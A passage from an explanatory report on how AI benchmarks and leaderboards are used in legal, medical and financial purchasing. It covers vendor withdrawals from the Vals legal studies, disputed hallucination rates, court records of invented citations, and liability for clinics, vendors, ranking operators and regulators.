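| February 2025, seven tasks | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters), Vincent AI (vLex), Harvey Assistant (Harvey), Oliver (Vecflow) | LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI entirely; Harvey and vLex each withdrew from one task |
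| October 2025, legal research | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, ChatGPT | Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in; vLex withdrew before publication |

Vals lets vendors withdraw until a report comes out, and LexisNexis did so in February after Vals had written the report. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking* predicted that people would, "rightly or wrongly", take the withdrawal as an indictment of the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) noted that at least one major vendor took part in the October study and then didn't want its results made public. Fewer vendors might agree to be tested if they couldn't withdraw, but the right to do so means that the published table over-represents products whose makers liked their scores, much as bond issuers could disclose only their best ratings. Vals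 also discloses that at least one vendor in each report is its customer.

Vendors could also choose their tasks, which affects their averages. In *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, Thomson Reuters advertises that CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than 10 points on each of four tasks. This is wrong. In Vals's table, CoCounsel led by that much on the average of the four tasks, but it led by only 2.1 points on extracting data and trailed by 2.2 on writing chronologies. Thomson Reuters also advertises that CoCounsel had the highest average of any vendor, 79.5%, which is misleading. Harvey's average was lower, at 77.5%, because it covered six tasks, including redlining. On the four tasks that CoCounsel entered, Harvey averaged 80.6%.

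Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law for the October report, and Vals later dropped one because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had produced them. Half of each score was for accuracy, 40% for citing valid and relevant sources, and 10% for being clear enough to send to a client. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. ChatGPT and the specialist products both scored 80% for accuracy, but the specialist products averaged six points more for their sources.

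That was a strong result for AI on realistic questions, but weaker evidence about safety. The lawyers gave fewer answers that scored zero. Vals thinks they lost marks elsewhere because their answers were shorter and left out some expected points. A client may be better off with a brief, incomplete answer than with a long one that is completely wrong, and an average score doesn't reflect that preference. Scores also fell by an average of 14 points on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. Each question specified where to search, and nobody could ask a follow-up, so the test left out some of the hardest parts of research.

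In a press release about its study results, Alexi said its product was 8% ahead of ChatGPT at citing valid primary sources of law, and described this as "tangibly reducing compliance and malpractice risk". Better citations could well reduce that risk, but the study only compared answers. It included no malpractice claims or other records of what happened to clients.

### The 2024 research tools and their disputed error rates

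Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale ran the best-known test of the market leaders' legal research tools. Their study, published in a journal in 2025, tested products from 2024. They asked just over 200 questions, including general research questions, questions tied to a particular court or date, requests for simple facts, and questions with a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so the results cover much more than invented cases.

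UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the study's range for the specialist tools as 17% to 33%. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI were at the lower end, and the AI research tool in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw was at the top. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, reached 43%. Access to real cases therefore seems to have helped, but much of the problem remained.

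Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found an error rate of about 10%. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, suggest that the two sets of questions may explain the difference, but outsiders can't check because the company didn't publish its questions. Two of the team, Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho, also worked on the Magesh study, so they aren't neutral in this dispute, but the explanation is still plausible. Suppose a tool gets 5% of routine questions wrong and 40% of difficult ones. Its error rate would be 33% on a test where four-fifths of the questions are difficult, and 10% on a test where a seventh are. A law firm would need to know its own mix of routine and difficult questions before it could use either figure.

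Guha and colleagues also describe a start-up, Paxton AI, that announced an accuracy of more than 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The test consisted only of questions about whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Even simple word-counting programs get almost every answer right, so the score is little help in judging whether Paxton's product invents law. A buyer who saw only the press release could reasonably have thought that Paxton had beaten the products in the Magesh study on the same test.

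The Vals reports don't update the 2024 figures. The February 2025 report left out legal research, and the October report has no scores for Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis. CoCounsel's results on summarising documents don't show how well it does legal research. A firm buying in late 2026 shouldn't assume that a third of answers will still be wrong, because the vendors have had more than two years to improve their research tools and have far stronger models available. But newer models' high scores on LegalBench don't establish that the problem has gone away.

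### Why court records can't rank the tools

Courts provide the most visible evidence of harm from legal AI. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, typically a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Vaquill AI (2026), a vendor that analysed the list, reports that it contained 2,184 cases after an update on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The list had 1,545 cases on 4 June, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), so it grew by about five cases a day, though some additions may be older decisions that came to light later.

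*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a January 2026 warning from Judge Linda Kevins of New York that mistakes in these briefs waste the court's and the other side's time and money. She added that they could damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Some cases also end in sanctions against the lawyer.

A law firm can't reliably tell which product is most error-prone by counting how often each one appears in the database, because a popular tool can appear in more cases than its rivals and still have a lower error rate. Vendors rarely disclose the usage figures needed to calculate that rate. Many decisions also don't name the tool, and others may give only the brand, without the version or settings.

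In every case, a lawyer or a person representing themselves also filed the document without checking it properly. If a tool invents a citation in one draft in 100 and its users catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, one filing in 1,000 will contain an invented citation. A tool that invents a citation in only one draft in 1,000 would lead to the same rate of bad filings if its users trusted it and caught none. A high rank could even make a tool look worse over time if lawyers responded by checking less.

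The database also misses whatever courts don't notice or mention. Charlotin says it doesn't cover every fake citation, and the volunteers who send in cases may be more active in some countries than in others. Opponents with good lawyers are more likely to catch a false citation. A mistake in a contract or a private letter of advice may never come before a judge. Charlotin also sells a tool for checking citations, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject, although anyone can look up the court decisions he lists.

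Court records are more useful for deciding what to test. They show that users file documents with invented quotations, outdated law, and real cases cited for points they don't support. Benchmark questions based on these mistakes would be closer to the known harm than a question about where the Federal Rules mention notice.

### The outcome data each sector collects

| Sector | What people record after using AI | Why the records don't yet show which tool is safer |
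|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Patients' health in trials, reports of harm, device recalls | The Kenyan trials tested one model, and recalls depend on sales and on how closely makers look for faults |
| Finance | Losses, complaints, corrected transactions, supervisors' findings | Most records stay inside banks and supervisory agencies, and they may not identify the model involved |
| Law | Court decisions about invented material | They cover only mistakes that a court noticed, with no count of uses and often no named tool |

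Medicine has the strongest evidence on whether AI tools help people, because some researchers assigned the tools at random and followed the patients. Law has the most public record of failures but the weakest basis for calculating how often they occur.

Finance may be the easiest field in which to test whether scores predict safe use, although little of its data is public. A bank knows how many payments it processes, how many it later corrects and how many customers complain. If it also recorded which version of a model made each decision, it could compare two models on the same kind of work within weeks. Lending would take longer to test because a bad loan may take years to default. To test a whole ranking, several banks would have to pool their results, but each would probably want to keep its losses private. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority supports live testing of AI, which could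 produce some of this evidence.

A law firm could start by logging each citation its staff correct and the tool that produced it, since they should already be checking citations before they file a document. If they checked 2,000 citations from each of two tools and found 40 bad ones from the first and 80 from the second, the error rates would be 2% and 4%. Chance would be unlikely to explain that difference if the errors were independent. The firm would have to assign research questions to the tools at random, since lawyers might otherwise give the harder ones to the tool they trust more.

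## Who is liable when a highly ranked system causes harm

An error log can also become evidence in court, where an injured person has to prove what went wrong and who should have prevented it. Suppose a clinic buys the triage tool ranked first on a medical leaderboard that the health ministry recommends. A patient types that she has jaw pain and nausea. The tool offers her a routine appointment in three days, and nobody at the clinic reads her message. That night she has a heart attack that leaves her disabled.

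A patient harmed by a highly ranked system could sue the clinic, the vendor, the leaderboard's operator or the ministry. Courts have little experience with AI leaderboards, so the best guides are older cases about ship radios, slippery shoes, breast implants and bonds.

### The clinic and the standard of care

The patient's most obvious claim is that the clinic was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care and this caused her injury. The clinic would answer that it bought the tool ranked first on a leaderboard the government recommended. That would count as evidence of care but would seldom be a full defence.

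In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US appeals court case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. The tugs' owner argued that it had followed normal practice, since most tug owners didn't supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held it liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, the clinic couldn't excuse itself by showing that every other clinic buys systems based on their leaderboard rank.

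Official standards offer only a little more protection. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts is an influential summary of US case law. Under section 288C, someone who obeyed a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. If obeying a binding rule isn't a full defence, following a recommended ranking can hardly be one. Texas law presumes that manufacturers aren't liable if a product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question, but a leaderboard isn't such a standard.

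*Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) shows how such evidence works at trial. A college football player lost part of his leg after a hospital doctor put it in a badly fitted cast. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws, but none of them settled what reasonable care required. A jury in the triage case could treat the ministry's recommendation the same way.

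In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand later reasoned that a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a trial on the clinic's own patients would have cost $30,000, and skipping it created a 5% chance of a $2 million injury that the trial would have prevented. P × L is then $100,000, so the clinic should have run the trial. If the chance were 1%, P × L would be $20,000, and skipping the trial would be reasonable.

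Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows how a high rank can matter. A good score may justify a lower estimate of P, the probability of harm, if the test resembles the clinic's work. A score on written exam questions does little to lower the estimate for patients who describe a heart attack as jaw pain. The score also has no bearing on other cheap precautions, such as having a nurse read every message that mentions pain.

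Individual doctors often have a better defence than the clinic. In most US states, a doctor who follows accepted medical practice has usually met the standard of care, even though *The T.J. Hooper* held that following an industry's custom can still be negligent. If most doctors came to rely on highly ranked triage tools, that reliance could become accepted practice. The clinic would find this defence harder to use, because choosing software is more of a management decision than a medical one.

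### When the clinic bought the fourth-ranked tool

A rank can also help the patient's case. If the clinic had bought the tool ranked fourth, her lawyer could ask why it had turned down three higher-ranked ones. Answering that the tool was cheaper would sound bad to a jury. A record showing that the tool did best on the clinic's own patients would be a very good answer. The clinic could also argue that a gap of one or two points between leading models means little.

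She would still have to prove that the choice caused her injury. Suppose the fourth-ranked tool misses ten of every 100 emergencies and the first-ranked tool misses eight. If those eight are among the same ten, the first-ranked tool would have caught only two of the cases the fourth missed. That gives her a 20% chance that it would have helped, but civil courts usually require more than 50%. If the tools miss different cases, the first would have caught all ten. She could test whether it would have caught hers by running her message through it, as long as the version on sale at the time still exists.

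Fear of being held liable for passing over a higher-ranked tool could influence purchases even if such claims rarely succeed. If something goes wrong, a manager can more easily justify having bought the first-ranked tool than the fourth. Clinics might therefore choose the top-ranked tool for legal protection, much as doctors order unnecessary tests. Courts could reduce that pressure by giving more weight to local testing than to ranks.

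Lawyers can't use a system's high rank as an excuse for a bad citation. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them after the other side couldn't find them. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers remained responsible for the accuracy of what they filed. A law firm might recover some of its losses from the vendor, but that wouldn't change its lawyers' duty to the court.

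### The vendor and product liability

Under US product liability law, the patient may not need to prove that the vendor was careless, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. However, courts often use a test close to negligence when the claim concerns a design or a warning. She might argue that the tool should have sent every message about jaw pain and nausea to a nurse, or that the vendor should have warned clinics that it misses unusual heart attacks.

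In many states, a patient who challenges a design must show that a safer and practical alternative existed. If the vendor's tool had ranked fourth, the leaderboard could help her, because the higher-ranked tools would be some evidence that a better one was feasible. That evidence would be weak unless those tools were better at spotting emergencies. A vendor in first place could reply that nobody had built anything better, but the patient could still win by showing that a simple rule for chest and jaw pain would have saved her.

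It is still uncertain in the United States whether software counts as a product, because courts developed product liability rules for physical goods. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app's design to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

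Some legislators want to make it easier for injured people to hold AI companies liable. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, which would classify chatbots as consumer products. Providers could be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

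The clinic may have its own claim against the vendor for breach of contract, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid. A clinic that paid $50,000 a year could be left with most of a $2 million judgment. A buyer that relies on a rank instead of testing the system itself should at least check whether the vendor will share the cost if the rank proves misleading.

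### When federal device review blocks a claim

The vendor might also argue that FDA approval prevents the patient from suing at all. Under federal law, a state's safety requirements for a medical device cannot differ from the federal ones. Two Supreme Court cases, both about heart devices made by Medtronic, show that whether this defence succeeds depends on the type of FDA review.

The plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the pacemaker through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The court let her claims proceed because that process had compared the pacemaker with an older device and not set safety requirements for its design. It noted that a 510(k) review took the FDA about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200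 for full premarket approval.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during an operation on a man's heart. The FDA had reviewed the device's design and labelling in detail before giving it full premarket approval, and Medtronic couldn't make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. The court held that federal law blocked claims that the design or labelling should have been safer. Patients can still sue a company for breaking state duties that match the federal requirements, for example by building a device differently from the approved design.

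Most AI devices have reached the US market through the 510(k) process, so *Lohr* is usually the closer precedent. If the triage tool falls outside the legal definition of a device, the federal bar on state device requirements doesn't apply. A leaderboard rank can't block a claim either, even when a public body recommends the leaderboard. The vendor of a highly ranked but unreviewed tool may therefore be more exposed to lawsuits than the maker of a fully approved device.

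### Advertised accuracy in Texas and at the FTC

Authorities can act against a misleading accuracy claim before anyone proves an injury. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time. An investigation by the Texas Attorney General found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate". *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced the state's settlement with Pieces that September.

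Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, the company denies wrongdoing and says it reported its hallucination rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute, and the settlement included no financial penalty.

The advertised rate would be very hard to prove. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination, and someone with medical knowledge would have to compare each one with the patient's record. A hospital that sees a claim like this should ask how many summaries the vendor checked and who decided which errors were "severe".

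The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, used a public ranking against a vendor in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. IntelliVision sold face recognition software for home security systems and told trade customers that it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The company had submitted its programs to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. None of these programs ranked in NIST's top 100 for missed matches on 19 December 2023.

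The complaint also challenged IntelliVision's claim of "zero gender or racial bias", because NIST's results showed different error rates by sex and region of birth. The company had advertised that it trained on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, also relied on the NIST ranking.

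The FTC voted 5–0 for the final order, which it says forbids claims about the software's accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing". The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). Qualified people must test the software objectively, using methods that experts accept, and the company must record details such as how many people the images show. When the FTC announced the case, it put the maximum penalty at $51,744 for each violation of such an order.

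NIST's results were useful here because they contradicted what the vendor told customers. A true claim is harder to challenge. If the triage vendor accurately advertised "first on the national medical leaderboard", the patient would have to argue that the claim misled clinics about safety in emergencies. She would have a better case if the vendor had added "safest for your patients", because the vendor would need evidence about patients to support that. The clinic is also more likely than the patient to have seen the advertisement and relied on it.

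### The leaderboard's operator

A leaderboard operator doesn't make or sell the tools it ranks, so strict product liability is a poor fit. A patient harmed by a highly ranked tool might still argue that the operator ran its test carelessly and that the clinic relied on the result.

*Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969) gives some support to a claim against a leaderboard's operator. Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped in them on her kitchen floor and sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had let the shoes' seller use the magazine's seal. The magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. A California appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because the publisher had presented itself as an expert, encouraged people to rely on the seal and profited from it. But the court rejected strict liability, which would have made the publisher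 pay even if it had tested the shoes carefully.

An operator that called its top-ranked tools "safe for clinical use" and charged vendors for a badge would resemble Hearst, while one that published scores and clearly explained the test's limits would look more like an ordinary publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. If buyers' software automatically consulted a leaderboard to choose a model, the leaderboard might be closer to a chart.

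Rating agencies have often defended their grades as opinions that the US Constitution protects as free speech. In *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999), the district sued over a negative article that Moody's had published about its bonds. Moody's won because the article expressed an opinion that the district couldn't prove false. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), however, a federal judge refused to extend that protection to ratings that the agencies had shared only with a select group of investors. A public leaderboard would have a better claim to free-speech protection than a private score prepared for one vendor's customers.

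The free-speech defence is also weaker for factual claims about how an operator works. The US government sued S&P for misrepresenting its ratings as objective and independent, and a judge rejected S&P's argument that such statements were too vague to be fraudulent. S&P settled with the federal government and several states for $1.375 billion in 2015. A leaderboard operator's statement that no vendor saw the questions is a factual claim, even though the ranking itself may be an opinion about which model is best. An operator that knowingly lied about this couldn't expect free-speech protection.

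Certifiers have more specific duties, but injured people have still struggled to hold them liable. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants containing cheap industrial silicone, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV announced all its factory inspections in advance, and the company hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that the implants might not meet the rules.

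National courts reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim in 2017 because she hadn't shown that TÜV had overlooked such evidence, but in 2020 it accepted that a certifier could in principle owe damages for failing in its duties. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. The EU later required certifiers of higher-risk devices to make unannounced inspections and to carry liability insurance unless the state covers the risk. The operator of an ordinary leaderboard has neither duty, so it might be unable to pay the patient even if she won.

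### The public body that recommended the test

The ministry is the hardest defendant to sue successfully. In the United States, Congress allows negligence suits against the federal government within limits, one of which protects officials' policy choices. *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) followed a fire that started in a passenger jet's toilet and killed most of the people on board. Federal officials had certified the jet after checking parts of the manufacturer's work and relying on the company for the rest. The Supreme Court held that deciding how much to check was a policy choice, so the families couldn't sue. Choosing a benchmark to recommend would probably count as a policy choice too.

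The protection ends when officials break a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that the government had licensed it without receiving test data that its own rules required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. If a law required an agency to remove a model from its recommended list after a certain number of serious incidents, and the agency failed to do so, a patient harmed by the model would have a similar argument.

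A second limit bars claims based on misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple paid too much for a house after a federal agency negligently overvalued it. They lost because their claim rested on false information from the government. A claim based on a faulty official benchmark score would be very similar, although a physically injured patient might argue that her case is different. The government can therefore make a ranking much more influential without taking on much legal risk.

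### What EU law changes

The patient is better placed in the European Union if she can use Directive 2024/2853, the new product liability law, which expressly includes software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software sold on its own.

Under the new directive, the patient has to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but she doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless. A tool is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how the vendor presented the tool, so advertising its rank could raise the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. The vendor can also be liable for a fault it introduced in an update, or for failing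 to supply an update the tool needed to stay safe.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. If the vendor refuses, or if the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes the tool was defective. The vendor can try to disprove this. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

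The vendor gets no matching presumption in its favour. Meeting safety rules is evidence that a product was safe, but it is a complete defence only if obeying the law caused the defect. A high benchmark score is even weaker evidence, because a benchmark is not a legal safety requirement.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that follows harmonised standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption helps vendors, but it concerns regulatory compliance rather than compensation, and ranking first on a leaderboard does not create it.

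The Act lists tools that triage patients in emergency care as high-risk. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to them from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. Once the requirements apply, clinics will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. A patient could use a clinic's failure to do so as evidence of negligence.

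Her claim against the clinic would still depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed common rules on fault for harm caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The product liability directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a borrower who wrongly loses a mortgage offer, or a client who loses a case because of an invented citation, has to rely on contract, negligence or the rules for the relevant profession.

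### Legal protection for certified AI

SAHI, the non-binding health AI strategy from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, would give standards a much bigger role in court. It proposes that liability depend on whether the developer, deployer, service provider or user caused the harm. Courts would assess each case on technical and clinical grounds, but compliance with established standards of safety, security and transparency "should form the basis" for determining liability.

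These two ideas could conflict in the triage case. If compliance were decisive, a vendor that had met every standard might escape liability for a tool that failed to recognise a common sign of a heart attack. If the court looked closely at the tool's design, compliance would be just one piece of evidence, as under section 288C. As IMPRI points out, the strategy also lacks guidance on how to divide liability for a clinical error among developers, hospitals and clinicians. Until a legislature or court settles this, an Indian patient would have to use existing negligence and consumer protection law.

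Several US states have considered linking certification to liability more directly. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a proposal from Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent checks on AI. A company could volunteer to have an independent verification organisation certify that it met a heightened standard of care in one area of risk, such as children's safety. In return, the company would get some protection from liability.

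California legislators weakened that protection in stages, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Ohio's bill would give vendors much more protection, according to Maisva's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026). Utah has already enacted a defence for AI developers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025) lists among new state legal protections.

| Measure | Status | Effect of certification or compliance in a lawsuit |
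|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, early AI draft | Replaced | Certification at the time of the injury is a defence to liability |
| California SB 813, later draft | Replaced | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person proves otherwise |
| California SB 813, final version | Law since 9 September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
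| Ohio HB 628, as introduced | Bill, with committee hearings in March 2026 | The court presumes that there is no liability, unless the injured person proves listed misconduct |
| Utah HB 452 | Enacted in 2025 | AI developers have a defence if they meet its conditions |

California's final version is close to the ordinary rule in *Darling*. The audit it describes covers a company's internal controls and processes for complying with state law, whereas the audit in an earlier draft covered the safety and reliability of the AI system itself. In the triage case, such an audit might show that the vendor kept good incident records, but not how often its tool missed heart attacks. Organisations applying to become official verifiers must list the benchmarks they plan to use, so benchmark scores could still reach court through their reports.

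Ohio's bill would leave the patient with a much harder case. The presumption would apply if a licensed organisation had verified the tool against the kind of risk that injured her. To overcome it, she would have to show that the defendant committed one of the listed kinds of misconduct, and her evidence would have to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than civil courts normally use. The list includes recklessness, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and failing to make a correction the verifier ordered, but not ordinary carelessness in designing the tool. She would also have to prove that the misconduct caused her injury.

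The case for this bargain is reasonable. Lawsuits come after the injury, and many injured patients never sue, often because they don't know software played a part. A good verifier could make a vendor fix a tool before anyone is hurt, which protects every patient. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds that outside assessments can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. A small vendor might also enter a risky field such as triage if it could predict its legal costs.

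The same paper warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If a verifier's test misses a fault, legal protection moves the cost of that mistake from the vendor to the patient. The protection can also discourage vendors from looking for faults. Suppose a vendor could spend $400,000 on extra testing that would prevent $1 million in injuries. If it expects to pay for 60% of those injuries, testing saves it $600,000 in payouts, which is more than the tests cost. If the presumption cuts its share to 10%, testing saves it only $100,000 in payouts, so skipping the tests is cheaper. Under the Ohio bill, a vendor that found a new risk would have to tell its verifier, but one that didn't look would have nothing to report, so the verifier would have to require the tests to make sure they were done.

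Verifiers may also have reasons to be lenient. California lets them charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, as rating agencies do, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a company could still switch verifiers after a bad assessment. Ohio's bill would counter this by requiring the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if an AI system it had approved caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent. That would give verifiers a strong incentive to be careful, but a single harm, such as one patient's heart attack, could close an organisation that had checked hundreds of tools well. The attorney general could give the verifier a chance to correct the problem first, and might need to do so often.

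Other states are moving more slowly. Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary verification pilot, Fathom reports, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of the idea. Illinois's July 2026 law instead requires large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

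A voluntary certificate could become a practical requirement even without a law. In Ohio, Lauren Wilson of Fathom told legislators that school systems and healthcare buyers might prefer vendors with a verification mark, according to an AI-written hearing summary from Citizen Portal. According to another of the site's AI-written summaries, *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance*, Logan Cullis of the American Consumer Institute supported the voluntary approach but warned against letting it become mandatory in practice. California's law rules out liability based solely on failure to meet one of its standards. In a state without that safeguard, a clinic that bought an uncertified triage tool could have to justify its choice, much like a clinic that bought the fourth-ranked tool.

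## How regulators can use benchmarks without making them licences

A government can keep a benchmark from becoming an unofficial licence by not publishing one, but many hospitals, banks and law firms would then have to choose between AI products with little information beyond vendors' brochures.

### What small buyers gain from an official test

Testing a diagnostic tool takes patient records, doctors to judge the answers and someone who understands statistics. Suppose a good test costs $50,000 and 400 small hospitals each need one. Testing separately would cost them $20 million in total, but sharing a $500,000 test would cost each hospital $1,250. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduces a draft guide, describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

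Large firms have trouble too. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, asked for views on AI testing in April 2025 and received 67 responses. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents complained that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error. Some said that firms therefore tend to use only models they have built themselves, which a rural clinic or a three-lawyer firm can't do.

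A shared test is also an inexpensive way to identify products that often fail. Publishing the results warns every buyer, whereas a hospital that finds a fault on its own may not tell anyone.

Tests built abroad can miss failures that matter locally, which is the best argument for a national platform like India's BODH. Suppose a model misses every case of tuberculosis. It would lose only one percentage point on an American test where 10 of the 1,000 cases involve tuberculosis, but on an Indian test where 150 do, it would lose 15 points, enough for buyers to notice. Banks and law firms have the same problem because lending rules and court procedures differ between countries.

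Official results also let authorities check advertising claims, as the FTC did when it used NIST's face recognition results against IntelliVision. Publishing nothing wouldn't stop people from assuming that AI products have official approval. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) describes an FCA survey of 666 British adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. Among the younger respondents, 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated.

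### The case against any public ranking

A regulator could accept all these arguments for publishing test results and still refuse to publish a ranking. A ranking only adds an order to the scores, and that order may reflect luck and doesn't show whether any product is good enough.

A ranking can also push buyers towards the same product. If 100 hospitals are split equally among ten triage tools, a faulty update to one tool affects ten hospitals, but if 80 of them have bought the top-ranked tool, a fault in it affects all 80 at once. The FCA already sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*), and an official ranking could make it worse.

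Rankings are also hard to retire. Once buyers have written a "top three" requirement into multi-year contracts, a regulator can't remove it by closing the leaderboard, just as section 939A didn't remove credit ratings from private contracts.

A regulator that publishes scores can't stop a newspaper or a vendor from ranking products by them, but it can make the ranking less useful by publishing separate error rates for each task and group of patients, with no overall score. Another option is to describe products without scoring them. Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*, reports growing interest in an American financial industry council's idea for a label describing data and its sources. Such a label doesn't rank products, but buyers have to understand what it lists, and small buyers often don't. Detailed results without an overall rank are probably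 the better compromise.

### Making a score harder to inflate

Keeping test questions hidden is the most direct protection against contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme in which developers volunteer their models for tests on unseen data in a closed environment. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026), so the results won't yet help a hospital choose a triage tool.

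Outsiders can't spot bad questions if the questions are hidden. An operator could replace a fifth of them each year and publish the ones it removes, which would let critics find errors, though only after those errors had affected scores. The operator would have to pay experts to write the replacements. It would also need to keep some questions the same from year to year, because otherwise a fall in scores might only mean that the new questions were harder.

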